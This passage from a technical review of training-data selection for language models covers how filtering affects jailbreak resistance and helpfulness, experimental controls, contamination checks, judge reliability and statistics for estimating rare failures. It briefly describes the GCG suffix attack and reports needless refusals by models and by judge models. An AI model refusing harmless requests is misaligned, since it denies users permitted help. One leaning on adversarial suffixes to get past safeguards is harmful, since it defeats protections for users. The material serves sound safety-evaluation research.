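4. Group the unsafe responses into clusters, score each pool example against its nearest cluster, and remove the highest-scoring 20%.

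With this compression, eight GPUs processed all 939,343 Tülu 3 examples in about an hour. The researchers then trained four models on the filtered data, using three seeds for each. The table shows the ASR under GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of characters to each harmful request to make the model more likely to comply. The last three columns are differences between the paper's scores, and a negative difference means a safer model.

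| Model | Full pool | Random 80% | Filtered 80% | Size effect | Selection effect | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.67 | 52.00 | 37.00 | +4.33 | −15.00 | −10.67 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.00 | 40.00 | 30.33 | +2.00 | −9.67 | −7.67 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.33 | 48.00 | 41.33 | −0.33 | −6.67 | −7.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 7.0 | −2.0 | −2.7 | −4.7 |

For the three small models, selection accounts for almost all of the improvement. The filtered models also resisted a second, multi-turn attack better than the random-subset models did. Refusals of harmless requests fell for three of the four models and rose by only 1.6 points for the other, so the models didn't become safer by refusing everything. The paper doesn't specify whether training started from base or chat versions.

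The filter removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, the mixture's two main safety sources. That is twice the overall rate, so keeping more safety examples can't explain the result. Tens of thousands of safety examples would still have remained, and some of those removed may have been poor ones. But when the filter removed 40% of the whole pool, Llama 3.2's ASR went back up to 39.00, slightly above the full-data result, possibly because the filter was then discarding data that supports refusals.

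### What each experiment controls for

| Experiment | Random set of the same size | Same number of steps as the full pool | Safety examples counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Yes | No | No |
| Layer-aware filtering, 20% removed | Yes | No full-pool model | No |
| DataShield, sets of 1,000 | Yes | No full-pool model | No |
| DataShield, 20% removed | No | No | No |
| Gradient tracing, 20% removed | Yes | Apparently | Yes, by source |

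Gradient tracing gives the clearest evidence that removing harmful influence makes a model safer, because its training settings list a single number of steps, 2,297, which suggests that all runs had the same number of updates. The SEAL and layer-aware tests include a random subset of the same size as the selected one, so fewer updates can't explain why the selected subset did better than the random one, though they could still explain some of its lead over the full dataset. Few experiments counted safety examples, but this probably matters little for programming or mathematics data, which is unlikely to contain many refusals.

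### Quality scores and safety effects

A quality score rates an example's text, so it may not reflect how training on that example changes the model's responses to other prompts. Even a score for how safe the text looks can have this problem. When *Follow the Gradient* used a Qwen3 8B judge to remove the 20% of examples with the least safe content, Qwen3 1.7B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 47.33, almost the same as when it was trained on the full pool.

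Some quality selectors may favour the riskier examples. When layer-aware filtering ranked the Alpaca examples by risk for Llama 3, the 1,000 riskiest had responses averaging 354 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset. A selector that keeps the longest responses would tend to keep these. But length is not a reliable measure of risk, because the examples that gradient tracing removed from Tülu 3 were clearly shorter than the rest in six of its 11 main parts.

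Models with the same test score can differ in safety. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 on programming data, the randomly reduced and filtered sets both gave a HumanEval score of 53.05, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 28% with the random set and 22% with the filtered one.

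## Training comparisons that separate the explanations

A subset may beat the full dataset because it has fewer wrong labels, matches the test better, contains fewer examples that are too hard, or gives the model fewer updates. To find out which, researchers have to train on more versions of the data, each differing from another in one known way.

### Six comparisons

1. Random control: average the scores from several random subsets of the selected set's size.
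2. Repair: correct the wrong labels among the discarded examples instead of deleting them, and train on the whole corrected pool. To keep the size fixed, repair a random subset instead.
3. Matching: sort the pool into groups by topic, length and format. Count the selected examples in each group, then draw that many at random from the same group.
4. Add-back: return the discarded safety examples to the selected subset, and nothing else.
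5. Larger model: train a larger model on exactly the same selected, random and full sets.
6. Equal steps: give every set the same number of updates.

The table shows what to expect if one explanation accounts for the whole difference between the subset and the pool. The safety column refers to the attack success rate (ASR).

| Comparison | Wrong labels removed | Drift toward the test | Safety examples lost | Redundancy | Hard examples removed |
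|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | Selected beats random | Selected beats random | ASR higher than random's only if the selector drops extra safety examples | Random about equals selected | Selected beats random |
| Repair | Repaired pool does at least as well as the subset | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Matching | Little gain over plain random | Matched subset comes close to the selected one | ASR changes only if refusals form a group | Little change | Little gain over plain random |
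| Add-back | Little change | Little change | ASR falls toward the pool's | Little change | Little change |
| Larger model | Gain remains | Gain remains | Higher ASR remains | Random still about equals selected | Gain shrinks |
| Equal steps | Gain remains | Gain remains | Higher ASR remains | Any win from fewer updates disappears | Gain remains |

A random control can't distinguish between wrong labels, drift and difficulty, because all three predict that the selected subset will outperform the random one. Repair and matching can distinguish between them, but most real gains probably have more than one cause, which makes the results harder to interpret.

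### Dividing a gain between two causes

Suppose a model scores 50 after training on the full pool, 48 on average after training on random subsets, and 54 after training on the selected subset. The smaller size costs two points and the selection adds six. Researchers then repair the random subset, match it to the selected one, and do both:

| Random subset | Original labels | Repaired labels |
|---|---|---|
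| Not matched | 48 | 50.5 |
| Matched to the selected subset | 52 | 53.5 |

Repairing the wrong answers alone adds 2.5 points, and matching the topics alone adds 4. These gains sum to 6.5, more than the whole selection effect, but doing both adds only 5.5 because the two changes overlap. For instance, if many of the wrong answers are in programming examples and the selector avoids programming, matching the topics also removes many of the errors, leaving fewer to repair.

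The credit each cause gets therefore depends on the order. If researchers repair the labels first, labels account for 2.5 points (48 to 50.5) and matching for 3 (50.5 to 53.5). If they match first, matching accounts for 4 points (48 to 52) and labels for 1.5 (52 to 53.5). Neither order is more correct, so a reasonable compromise is to average them, which gives 2 points to labels and 3.5 to matching. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The remaining 0.5 points, from 53.5 to the selected subset's 54, could come from an unmatched feature or from chance.

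Researchers who tested only repair would attribute 2.5 points to labels and could not detect the overlap. To measure the overlap, they need a full factorial design, which trains on every combination of the factors. With two factors, the combinations are the four cells of the table. Adding a third factor, such as whether the subset includes the discarded safety examples, gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the data (or "arms"), which take 24 runs at three seeds per arm. Training on the full pool and the selected subset, also with three seeds each, adds six runs.

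All eight arms are needed, even though running fewer would save money, because the three factors can come in six orders and the average over those orders uses every arm. Twelve of the 24 runs have repaired labels and 12 don't, so all 24 help measure the effect of repair. The same is true of the other two factors. Each seed should use a new random draw so that one lucky draw doesn't affect all eight arms on every seed.

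### Repair needs trustworthy labels

Deleting mislabeled examples changes both the error rate and the number of examples. In their study of preference noise, Gao and colleagues did not replace the pairs they deleted because collecting new ones can be too expensive. Correcting the labels keeps the number of examples fixed, but requires knowing the right labels. Reversing a whole group of labels, as in the flipping test for Selective DPO, also makes the correct ones wrong.

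#### Errors that the researchers added

Chen and Mueller (2024), in *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning*, compared deletion with correction on SQuAD, DROP and a set of emails to classify, after corrupting 20% of the answers in each. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate how likely each answer is to be good, using the model that they will later fine-tune, and drop the less trusted half of the data.
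2. Fine-tune the model on the rest.
3. Have the fine-tuned model answer every prompt again, and replace an original answer when the base model is at least 80% confident that the new one is better.

The table shows accuracy on uncorrupted test questions.

| Model and dataset | Corrupted pool | Filtered | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, SQuAD | 49.86 | 59.86 | 71.44 |
| Llama 2 7B, emails | 50.67 | 49.67 | 52.33 |
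| Llama 2 7B, DROP | 44.70 | 47.40 | 50.50 |
| GPT-3.5, SQuAD | 64.50 | 81.51 | 81.90 |
| GPT-3.5, emails | 43.00 | 46.67 | 56.33 |
| GPT-3.5, DROP | 56.80 | 71.70 | 73.00 |

Filtering beat the corrupted pool in five of the six cases, and correction beat filtering in all six, by 0.4 to 11.6 points. This is what the label explanation predicts. But the filter dropped half the data although only a fifth was corrupted, so it must have discarded at least three-eighths of the uncorrupted examples. Correction restored some of the discarded prompts, so its lead over filtering comes from more examples as well as better answers.

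The results also lack the two most useful controls, which are training on a random half of the corrupted pool and training on the original, uncorrupted data. The second would show how much a perfect repair could achieve.

#### Removing or flipping the same pairs

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, ran the closest thing to a repair test on real preference data. They flagged suspect pairs in four datasets, then either removed them or swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Their most successful selector flags a pair when more than half of six public reward models score the rejected response higher. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to responses from Llama 3 8B after DPO.

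| Pool | Full pool | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the flagged pairs did better than flipping their labels on all four datasets, and in six of eight comparisons with two other selectors that flag a fixed set of pairs. If reversed labels were the only problem, flipping should have done at least as well, because it keeps more data. On HH, flipping clearly beat the full pool, so many of those labels probably were reversed. On the other three datasets, flipping was worse than leaving the labels alone, which suggests that many of the flagged labels were correct or that the pairs had some other fault.

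Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions that came with no product data. Swapping two generic responses to a prompt like that doesn't make the pair useful. Flipping also changed the SFT data as well as the DPO labels, because the researchers first trained each model by SFT on the chosen responses. The main comparison doesn't include random removal of the same number of pairs, so part of the benefit of removal could come from fewer updates.

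Other studies have had more success with flipping. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that DPO on flipped labels beat DPO on the original ones for both HH and TL;DR, which agrees with Yeh and Li's result on HH. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes a similar gain for reward models after reversing the 20% of pairs with the weakest support for their labels. These comparisons show that changing the labels helped, but determining whether a subset's gain came from losing reversed labels also requires comparing flipping with removal.

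#### Rewriting changes more than the error

Repairing an instruction example means writing a new response, which may differ from the old one in length, tone and format as well as correctness. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) took 123,786 examples that a selector would discard and used GPT-4o mini to build 54,888 new ones from them, mostly by combining two or more examples. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks. The random and rewritten sets came from the discarded examples.

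| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool, 300,932 | 48.7 | 56.8 |
| High-scoring examples, 131,247 | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| All discarded examples | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Random discarded examples | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| Discarded examples, each rewritten separately | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| New examples combining several sources | 52.2 | 57.4 |

Rewriting each example on its own is the closest of these methods to repair, and it did about two points worse than a random selection of unrewritten examples. The combined examples did best, but apparently not because they were all correct. Yang and colleagues checked 30 of them by hand and found that only 18 had faithful, consistent answers and only 14 passed all five checks. They acknowledge that their method may also have changed the mix of tasks and topics, so crediting the gains to quality alone would require "distribution-matched comparisons".

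As a placebo, the repairing model could also rewrite a sample of responses that were already correct, without changing their content. If that raises the score as much as the real repair does, the benefit comes from the repairer's style.

Training on wrong answers doesn't always do harm. Kopiczko and colleagues had Qwen3 8B solve mathematics problems and split the solutions by whether the final answer was right. They then trained one copy of Olmo 3 7B on 400 right solutions and another on 400 wrong ones, each for 16 epochs. The copy trained on wrong solutions scored higher on AIME 2024 (40.0% against 37.3%) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (29.3% against 23.4%). The copy trained on right solutions scored slightly higher on AIME 2025. But the wrong solutions probably came from harder problems, which would mean the two sets differ in difficulty as well as correctness. A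 repair test would remove that difference by correcting the wrong solutions and keeping the problems the same.

### Matching misses hidden features

Researchers can match subsets only on features they think to measure, and some selectors depend on less obvious ones. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) examines selectors that prefer responses to which a model assigns a high average log-probability. The length of the individual reasoning steps affected this score much more than total length did. Longer responses tended to score higher, but the effect of step length outweighed this, and the selected responses averaged about 9,800 tokens while the others averaged about 15,400. A random subset matched on total length could therefore still differ from the selected one in step length.

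Preference data has a similar problem. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) checked the pairs kept by TracIn, a selector that estimates each example's influence on a target task. When TracIn kept 10% of the pool, the label favoured the shorter response in 80.6% of the kept pairs, compared with 39.9% of random pairs. Two sets of pairs can have identical topics and response lengths and still differ in how often the label favours the shorter response. Driss and colleagues note that their check doesn't show that this difference affected the results.

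Researchers can look for hidden features by training a classifier to tell the selected examples from the matched ones. If it does much better than chance on examples it hasn't seen, the two sets still differ in some way, though the difference may not matter for the test.

A matched random subset can also share too many examples with the selected subset. Suppose a group contains 400 examples and the selector took 300 of them. A random draw of 300 from that group would share about 225 examples with the selected subset, including any unusually good labels those examples have. The matched subset would then score close to the selected one even if topic and format did not contribute to the selected subset's advantage. Researchers should report the overlap and use broader groups when it is large.

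#### A match on instruction length

*MADS* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a matched control. The researchers selected 15% of a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, using a method that favors complex instructions and examples that together activate a wide range of a model's neurons. Longer instructions tend to activate more neurons, so they also trained Llama 2 7B on a random subset with the same distribution of instruction lengths as the selected one. By their measure, the length-matched subset improved on the full pool by 2.28% and the selected subset by 5.10%.

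That suggests length accounts for less than half of the gain, but this depends on how you average. Bai and colleagues average the percentage change on each of six tests. A rise from 15.61 to 18.05 on HumanEval therefore counts as 15.6%, about half of the selected subset's total percentage change, although it represents only about four of the test's 164 problems. Averaging the scores themselves gives 45.36 for the full pool, 46.47 for the matched subset and 46.76 for the selected one, so the matched subset gets about four-fifths of the gain.

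Even that share may not be due to length. Training ran for three epochs on every set, so both small sets gave the model far fewer updates than the pool did. A random 15% of the pool might have scored just as well as the length-matched subset, but the main results don't include one.

*ProDS* (2025) tests the effect of length by starting with a selected 5% of Alpaca and building another subset with the same mix of topics but the longest responses available. Performance hardly changed, so response length was probably not what made that selection work. Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the longest 10% of pairs in the Skywork data. It scored 73.0% on RewardBench, while a random 10% gave 71.9% and their own selector did clearly better than both. Length therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the longest pairs don't match the selected pairs in length, so this comparison can't show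 how much length contributed.

### Adding safety examples back

Add-back changes the size of the subset and, more importantly, its mix. In the earlier case, the pool has 60,000 examples, 300 of them about safety, and the selector keeps 3,000, five of them about safety. Returning the other 295 makes the subset about 10% larger and raises the share of safety examples to 9%, compared with 0.5% in the pool. A model trained on this subset could have a lower ASR than the full-pool model, and it might start to refuse harmless requests.

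Three versions of the subset would make the result easier to interpret:

- All 295 safety examples return, and 295 randomly chosen other examples leave, so that the size stays at 3,000.
- Ten return and ten others leave, which restores the pool's share of 0.5%.
- The selector's subset gains 295 random examples from the rest of the discarded data, as a control for size.

If the version with ten safety examples is as safe as the full-pool model, the share of safety examples matters most. If only the version with all 295 is as safe, their number matters more. Researchers should also test the models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because the version that refuses most often would look best on ASR alone.

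The closest published experiment is in *WildTeaming at Scale*, which compares Tülu 2 models trained with and without refusals. This amounts to an add-back test, since one training set is the other plus the deleted refusals. But a keyword search chose what to delete, so the experiment shows that losing refusals does harm without showing that quality selectors remove them. UltraMix's developers also put pairs back, but mainly for mathematics and code.

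### Larger models and difficulty

If a subset beats the full dataset because the full dataset contains examples that are too hard for the model, the subset's advantage should shrink as the model grows. Testing this requires the same subset at every model size, because a selector that uses the model's own loss would choose different examples for each size, changing the data along with the model.

Some existing results allow a rough version of this test. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, selection affected scores on judged tests about as much for the 8B model as for the 1.7B model, so difficulty is unlikely to explain that selector's effect, at least in that size range.

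A shrinking gain is harder to interpret. The subset Bai and colleagues selected improved Llama 2 7B by an average of 1.4 points, but improved Llama 3 8B, a much stronger model of almost the same size, by only 0.7. Their method tends to select complex instructions, so it can't have helped the weaker model by removing hard examples. The stronger model may have had less room to improve, and it also trained for twice as many epochs. Researchers therefore need a random-subset control at every model size and tests on which the largest model scores well below the maximum.

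### Equal steps can favour the small set

Equal steps should remove any advantage that a subset gets from fewer updates. But Kopiczko and colleagues found that the extra repetition can be a large advantage in itself. They trained Olmo 3 7B on random subsets of long reasoning examples, always for 51,200 updates:

| Random examples | Epochs | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.7 | 22.3 | 11.5 |
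| 12,800 | 4 | 33.3 | 29.2 | 20.2 |
| 3,200 | 16 | 42.3 | 39.2 | 34.0 |

No selector chose the examples, yet the model trained on the smallest of these sets scored more than twice as high on AIME 2024 as the one trained on the largest. The researchers had even tuned the learning rate on the largest set. Much of the gain seems to come from the models learning to finish their responses. Averaged over the dataset sizes tested, models trained for one epoch completed 24% of their responses within the 30,000-token limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs.

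Too much repetition can also hurt performance. With the same number of updates, Qwen3 4B averaged 29.1% after eight epochs on 6,400 examples but only 12.4% after 128 epochs on 400. Comparing runs with equal updates could therefore make the same selector look good or bad, depending on subset size.

The safest approach is to train each selected and random subset twice, once for the same number of epochs as the full pool and once for the same number of steps, and to add a shorter run on the full pool to see whether less training is enough. The shorter run needs its own learning-rate schedule, because stopping a long run partway leaves the learning rate higher than it would be at the end of a planned short run.

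### Comparisons that appear to be missing

Random controls are now fairly common, and the studies above include partial tests of repair and matching. But none of them repairs and matches the same random subset, so they can't show how much the two effects overlap. None adds back only the safety examples that a quality selector discarded and then measures the ASR, and none trains models of several sizes on hard examples with expert-verified labels.

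Chen and Mueller's approach would be an easy way to start a factorial design. Researchers who corrupt the data themselves can restore every original answer exactly, without relying on a repairer. They could also place most of the errors in one topic and check whether the averaged split credits labels and topics correctly. However, artificial errors may be easier to find than real ones and may do more or less damage.

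## Test sets and sample sizes that can show the difference

Even a carefully designed training comparison is useful only if the test can detect a difference in the results. On a test with 30 harmful requests, for instance, chance alone can shift the score by more than ten points.

### Tests that played no part in selection

If researchers used a benchmark to choose data or a threshold, the final score should come from a different benchmark. Splitting one benchmark in half avoids reusing the same questions, but it isn't enough because both halves share a format and style. A subset that suits one half will probably do well on the other too.

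Newly written prompts are a stronger check. The writers should start after the selector and its settings are final. They also shouldn't have seen the training data or worked closely with the people who wrote it, as LIMA's test writers had.

### Overlap with the training data

Most overlap checks look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A script searches the training data for every n-gram in the test items and flags the examples that match. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for 8-grams shared with 208 benchmarks. The search gave rare n-grams more weight than common ones and required a closer match for short test items than for long ones. The highest overlap was in the SFT reasoning data, where it flagged 0.026% of documents.

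Someone still has to read the matches to see why the text overlaps. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) searched for shared 13-grams and found them in 73 of 15,026 test items. Of these, 26 were legal boilerplate, such as the name of a statute, which is identical wherever it appears. Another 23 were past exam questions that websites had republished, 19 came from datasets that shared text with the benchmarks, and five were well-known cultural or literary material.

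N-gram searches also miss many reworded problems. "A train covers 60 miles in two hours. What is its average speed?" is the same problem as "How fast does a train go on average if it takes two hours to travel 60 miles?", but they share no more than two words in a row. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) calls such pairs semantic duplicates and reports that standard methods removed few of those it found in real training data. They were rare in the data as a whole, yet most test items had at least one.

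A second search can compare meaning instead of words. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes turning each test item and training example into a vector and keeping pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.95. Exact matching had already caught the near-copies above 0.95. Different questions on the same topic can also score between 0.75 and 0.95, so the pairs need to be checked before they are counted as copies.

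Overlap between training data and test sets doesn't always raise scores. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) found no consistent difference in its pretraining comparison when it removed documents that overlapped with the tests, though it warns that translated test items can evade text searches and still inflate results.

Researchers making a claim about a subset should run these searches separately on the full pool, the selected subset and the random subsets, because the pool's overlap rate alone can't show whether the selector favored test-like examples. If 0.1% of the pool matches the test and 1% of the selected subset does, test-like examples are ten times as common in the subset as in the pool.

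### Fixed answers, judges and length

Tests with fixed answers should be used alongside judged ones, since scores on the two can move in opposite directions. After Menezes and colleagues gave their model safety training, its judged score rose from 2.54 to 2.67 out of 10, while the share of prompts on which it followed every formatting instruction fell from 27.8% to 22.2%. However, all six models' scores on the formatting measure are multiples of 1/36, so the test may have had only 36 prompts, in which case the drop was two prompts.

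Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by Kohli that nine leading judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. Judges from different developers are therefore more useful than several versions of one model.

The kind of question also affects how consistently judges answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges the same items under two differently worded instructions. To isolate the effect of wording, they subtracted each judge's disagreement with itself on identical prompts. Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, but by only 4.5 points when they chose the better of two responses. Merging the five ratings into two removed more than half of the loss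 on ratings, so much of that loss seems to come from the wider scale.

Comparisons scored by a judge should report a length-controlled win rate alongside the raw one. Researchers should also check how many responses hit the generation limit, because a subset of long examples could teach a model to write long answers that a low limit would cut short. Menezes and colleagues found that one model's responses were incomplete up to 32% of the time with a limit of 512 tokens, so they regenerated every model's responses with a limit of 1,024.

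Results by category can reveal a loss that the average hides, as with the coding examples in AlpaGasus. But with many categories, some will differ by chance. If two models are equally good at 29 independent skills, the probability that at least one shows a "significant" difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁹, or 77%. The Holm correction deals with this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. With 29 skills, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/29, the next below 0.05/28, and so on.

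### Harmful compliance and needless refusal

A safety test needs harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. When asked "How do I kill a Python process?", Llama 2 declined to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process". XSTest pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones, and OR-Bench has a large set of harmless prompts that look risky.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between needless refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). Four of their results on OR-Bench show why one rate can't stand in for the other:

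| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Results also depend on the test. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 1.6% of those in XSTest. An overall average can also hide higher failure rates in some categories. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about social groups, Airavata's rate of harmful compliance was 4.2% overall but 9.0% for prompts about mental disability.

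A selector that keeps the refusals in a pool but drops most of the ordinary examples could make a model refuse more harmless prompts, even though it adds no refusals to the data. Menezes and colleagues kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed and varied the amount of general data mixed with them. When general data made up 10% of the mix, the model refused 11 of 34 harmless prompts. It refused two at 50% and four at 60%, though that last difference could easily be chance.

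### How many prompts a test needs

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that reasonably fit a result. For a share p of n prompts, the Wilson interval, which works fairly well for small samples, is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. LIMA answered 24 of 30 sensitive prompts safely, which gives an interval of about 63% to 90%. For the ten prompts with malicious intent, six safe answers give an interval of about 31% to 83%. A model trained on a subset could be twice as safe as another and still get the same score on a test this small.

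A model that passes all 300 prompts in a test may still have a true failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, it has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing all 300. In general, after n prompts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than measuring one. To have an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a difference between failure rates p and q at the 5% significance level, each model needs about

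n = 7.85 [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

prompts.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 20.8% and 59.1% | 22 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 3% | 765 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.3% | 7,800 |

The first row uses the Tülu 2 models trained with and without refusals, and almost any safety test would show the difference between them. Most selectors probably have smaller effects. If training on a subset triples the failure rate from 1% to 3%, a test with 100 or 200 harmful prompts usually won't detect the increase.

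Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed. McNemar's test then uses only the prompts on which one model fails and the other succeeds, and checks whether they favour one model more often than a coin flip would. If one model fails on six prompts that the other handles safely, and the reverse never happens, the p-value is 0.03. With five such prompts it is 0.06. Pairing can also show differences between models with the same overall rate. The Manacá model and one of its rivals each refused 17 of 184 harmless prompts, with no overlap.

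The formulas assume that prompts are independent. A test with ten versions of each of 30 requests has 300 prompts. If the results for versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, those prompts provide about as much information as 55 independent ones (300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55).

### When the judge doesn't give a score

A judge model can decline to score a response to a sensitive request, and if the script leaves out missing scores, the sample shrinks unnoticed. Menezes and colleagues found this in the six-item safety category of a Portuguese version of MT-Bench. Their judge, a Claude model, refused to score two of the items for every model, whatever the response. The average therefore came from four items, and the same thing had happened in eight of the project's earlier results files. Losing the same two items for every model doesn't favour any of them, but four scores are too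 few to distinguish a model that averages 9.00 from one that averages 9.75.

Refusal rates also vary between judges. In the study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, one Claude Sonnet judge declined about a quarter of its calls on passages about COVID-19, while most other judges declined none. The researchers separately recorded verdicts, refusals flagged by the provider, and responses their script couldn't read.

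A small share of missing scores can affect many responses. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a test of a dental hygiene chatbot, the judge Gemma 4 31B left out 1.6% of its scores. Each response needed seven scores, so 10.4% of responses were missing at least one. The gaps were more common with longer prompts and recurred when the researchers reran the judge. Dropping incomplete responses would therefore change the mix of prompts as well as the sample size.

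Suppose a test has 300 harmful prompts, and the judge finds three harmful responses among the 270 it scores. The reported rate is 1.1%, but the rate across all 300 could be anywhere from 1%, if none of the 30 unscored responses were harmful, to 11%, if all of them were. Researchers should report both limits, or have a person or another judge score the missing responses.

Judges also disagree about what counts as harm. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges across all their models and tests. The refusal rates the judges measured on harmless prompts correlated at 0.990, but the rates of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356. One judge put Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, which is about a tenfold difference, compared with threefold between 1% and 3%. According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), one judging prompt gave an average harmfulness score of 0.961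 out of 1 to responses that agreed to a harmful request but contained nothing useful.

When failures are rare, reading the flagged responses by hand can change the result substantially. Menezes and colleagues' automatic rule counted six of 218 responses as failures to refuse, but hand reading found that only one was harmful, which lowered the failure rate from 2.8% to 0.46%. Researchers should also read some of the responses that the rule counted as safe, since it can miss failures.

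*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) describes a setup that avoids several of these problems. Two judges from companies whose models are not being tested label refusal and unsafe compliance separately, because a response can warn the user and then help anyway. Missing verdicts stay missing instead of counting as safe.

### Failures too rare for an ordinary test

Most safety tests collect one response per prompt, which can hide large differences. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful prompts. With one response per prompt, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each complied with 1.6% of the prompts. With 10,000 responses per prompt, Llama complied at least once on 74.0% of the prompts and Qwen on 63.9%.

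Some of those failures may be judge errors. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail at least once on 63% of the prompts. OLMo 3 7B appeared to fail on only 17.9%, so the judge must have wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 of its safe responses. That error rate could differ between models.

#### Making failures more common

Importance sampling estimates a rare failure rate without collecting thousands of responses to each prompt. Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations to make harmful responses more likely, then correct for the change by counting each harmful response y as p(y)/q(y) failures, where p(y) is the original model's probability of that response and q(y) is the altered model's.

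Suppose the altered model fails 10% of the time, and each of its harmful responses is 1,000 times as likely as under the original model. In 500 responses it will produce about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.001. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. Angell and colleagues report that the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

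The estimated failure rate applies to only one wording of a prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was about one in eight million on a question about spreading xenophobia, but 28% on the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. A test therefore needs several wordings of each request, even though they don't count as independent prompts.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, designed a method for fine-tuned models in particular. It has three steps:

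1. Reverse and exaggerate the change that fine-tuning made to the model's token probabilities, which makes a failure that fine-tuning had suppressed common again.
2. Without labelling any responses, find a level of exaggeration at which failures are common but not yet near their maximum rate.
3. Label about 1,000 responses at that level. Use the failures to estimate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes, and extend the line back to the fine-tuned model.

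Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. The tests used only Qwen3 8B and short pieces of code. Importance sampling was often more accurate, but it failed badly when the exaggerated model rarely produced the original model's kind of failure. In one case, importance sampling gave an estimate that was 1.3% of the direct count, while the estimate from the extended line was 31% too high.

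Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model rather than an altered one, and put more of the effort into partly written responses that seem likely to end in a failure. An estimate of zero from any of these methods needs caution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an older method, which searches for inputs that trigger a failure, often finds none for the rarest failures and returns zero.

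#### Forecasting from a smaller test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the case where the most dangerous prompt is missing from the test. They estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces a harmful output, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it.

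For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, p is 0.0001 at the threshold for the riskiest 1% and 0.001 at the threshold for the riskiest 0.1%. Then −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it keeps falling by a quarter for every tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 5.18 at 10,000 prompts and 3.89 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore have a failure probability of about 2%, or 20 times the highest in the test.

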